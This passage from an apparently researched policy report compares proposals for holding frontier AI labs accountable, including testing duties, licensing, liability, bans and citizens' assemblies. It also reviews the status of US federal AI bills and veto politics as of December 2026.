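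Power is also less dangerous when several bodies hold it. Lawsuits help spread it, because a judge and jury decide each case and a president cannot remove them. Kornbluh proposes letting citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that they could act when the federal government wouldn't. A hostile Congress or president would have a harder time defunding a regulator with its own source of money. Kornbluh also wants the law to impose specific duties on the regulator, so that courts can enforce them even if the president replaces its head.

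A statutory ban with clear definitions leaves officials less room to favour a friendly company than licensing or public ownership, which rely most on officials' judgement. No testing law would have applied when President Trump put pressure on Nvidia's board, because he needed no formal power to do so.

The table applies the five-question test to each proposal, assuming that Congress or another government adopted it in a reasonably strong form.

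| Proposal | Who would decide? | Must they explain it? | To whom? | Can that forum impose a consequence? | Do the people affected have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and outside testing | The lab, unless officials step in | Yes | A regulator | Yes | Voters at home, indirectly |
| A licensing agency | The agency | Yes, if the law demands written reasons | Courts and Congress | Yes | Voters at home, indirectly |
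| Liability | The lab | Yes, after someone sues | Courts | Yes, up to what the lab can pay | Injured people can sue, including some abroad |
| Ban or pause | Congress | Yes | Voters | Yes, at elections | Voters at home only |
| Separating the layers | Each separated company | No more than now | Its shareholders | Yes | No |
| Public compute | The body that runs the site | Yes, if its rules say so | Its members and funders | Yes | Members do; others only as taxpayers |
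| Joint public project | The partner governments | Yes, though often in secret | One another and their parliaments | Yes | Voters in partner countries |
| Citizens' assembly | Still the lab or the government | Only if a law requires a reply | The assembly | No | Yes, through a random sample |

An assembly and an agency have complementary strengths. If a law required the agency to respond to an assembly's recommendations in writing, and let a court enforce that duty, the public would get a real hearing without having to judge technical evidence.

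### What can become law

None of the federal proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, as recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block models with limits on state laws.

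Other bills have yet to pass. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

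Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need many Republicans. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected vetoes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Trump cannot veto California's laws, and the state's governor-elect has promised to start working with the legislature in January on the expert report's recommendations.
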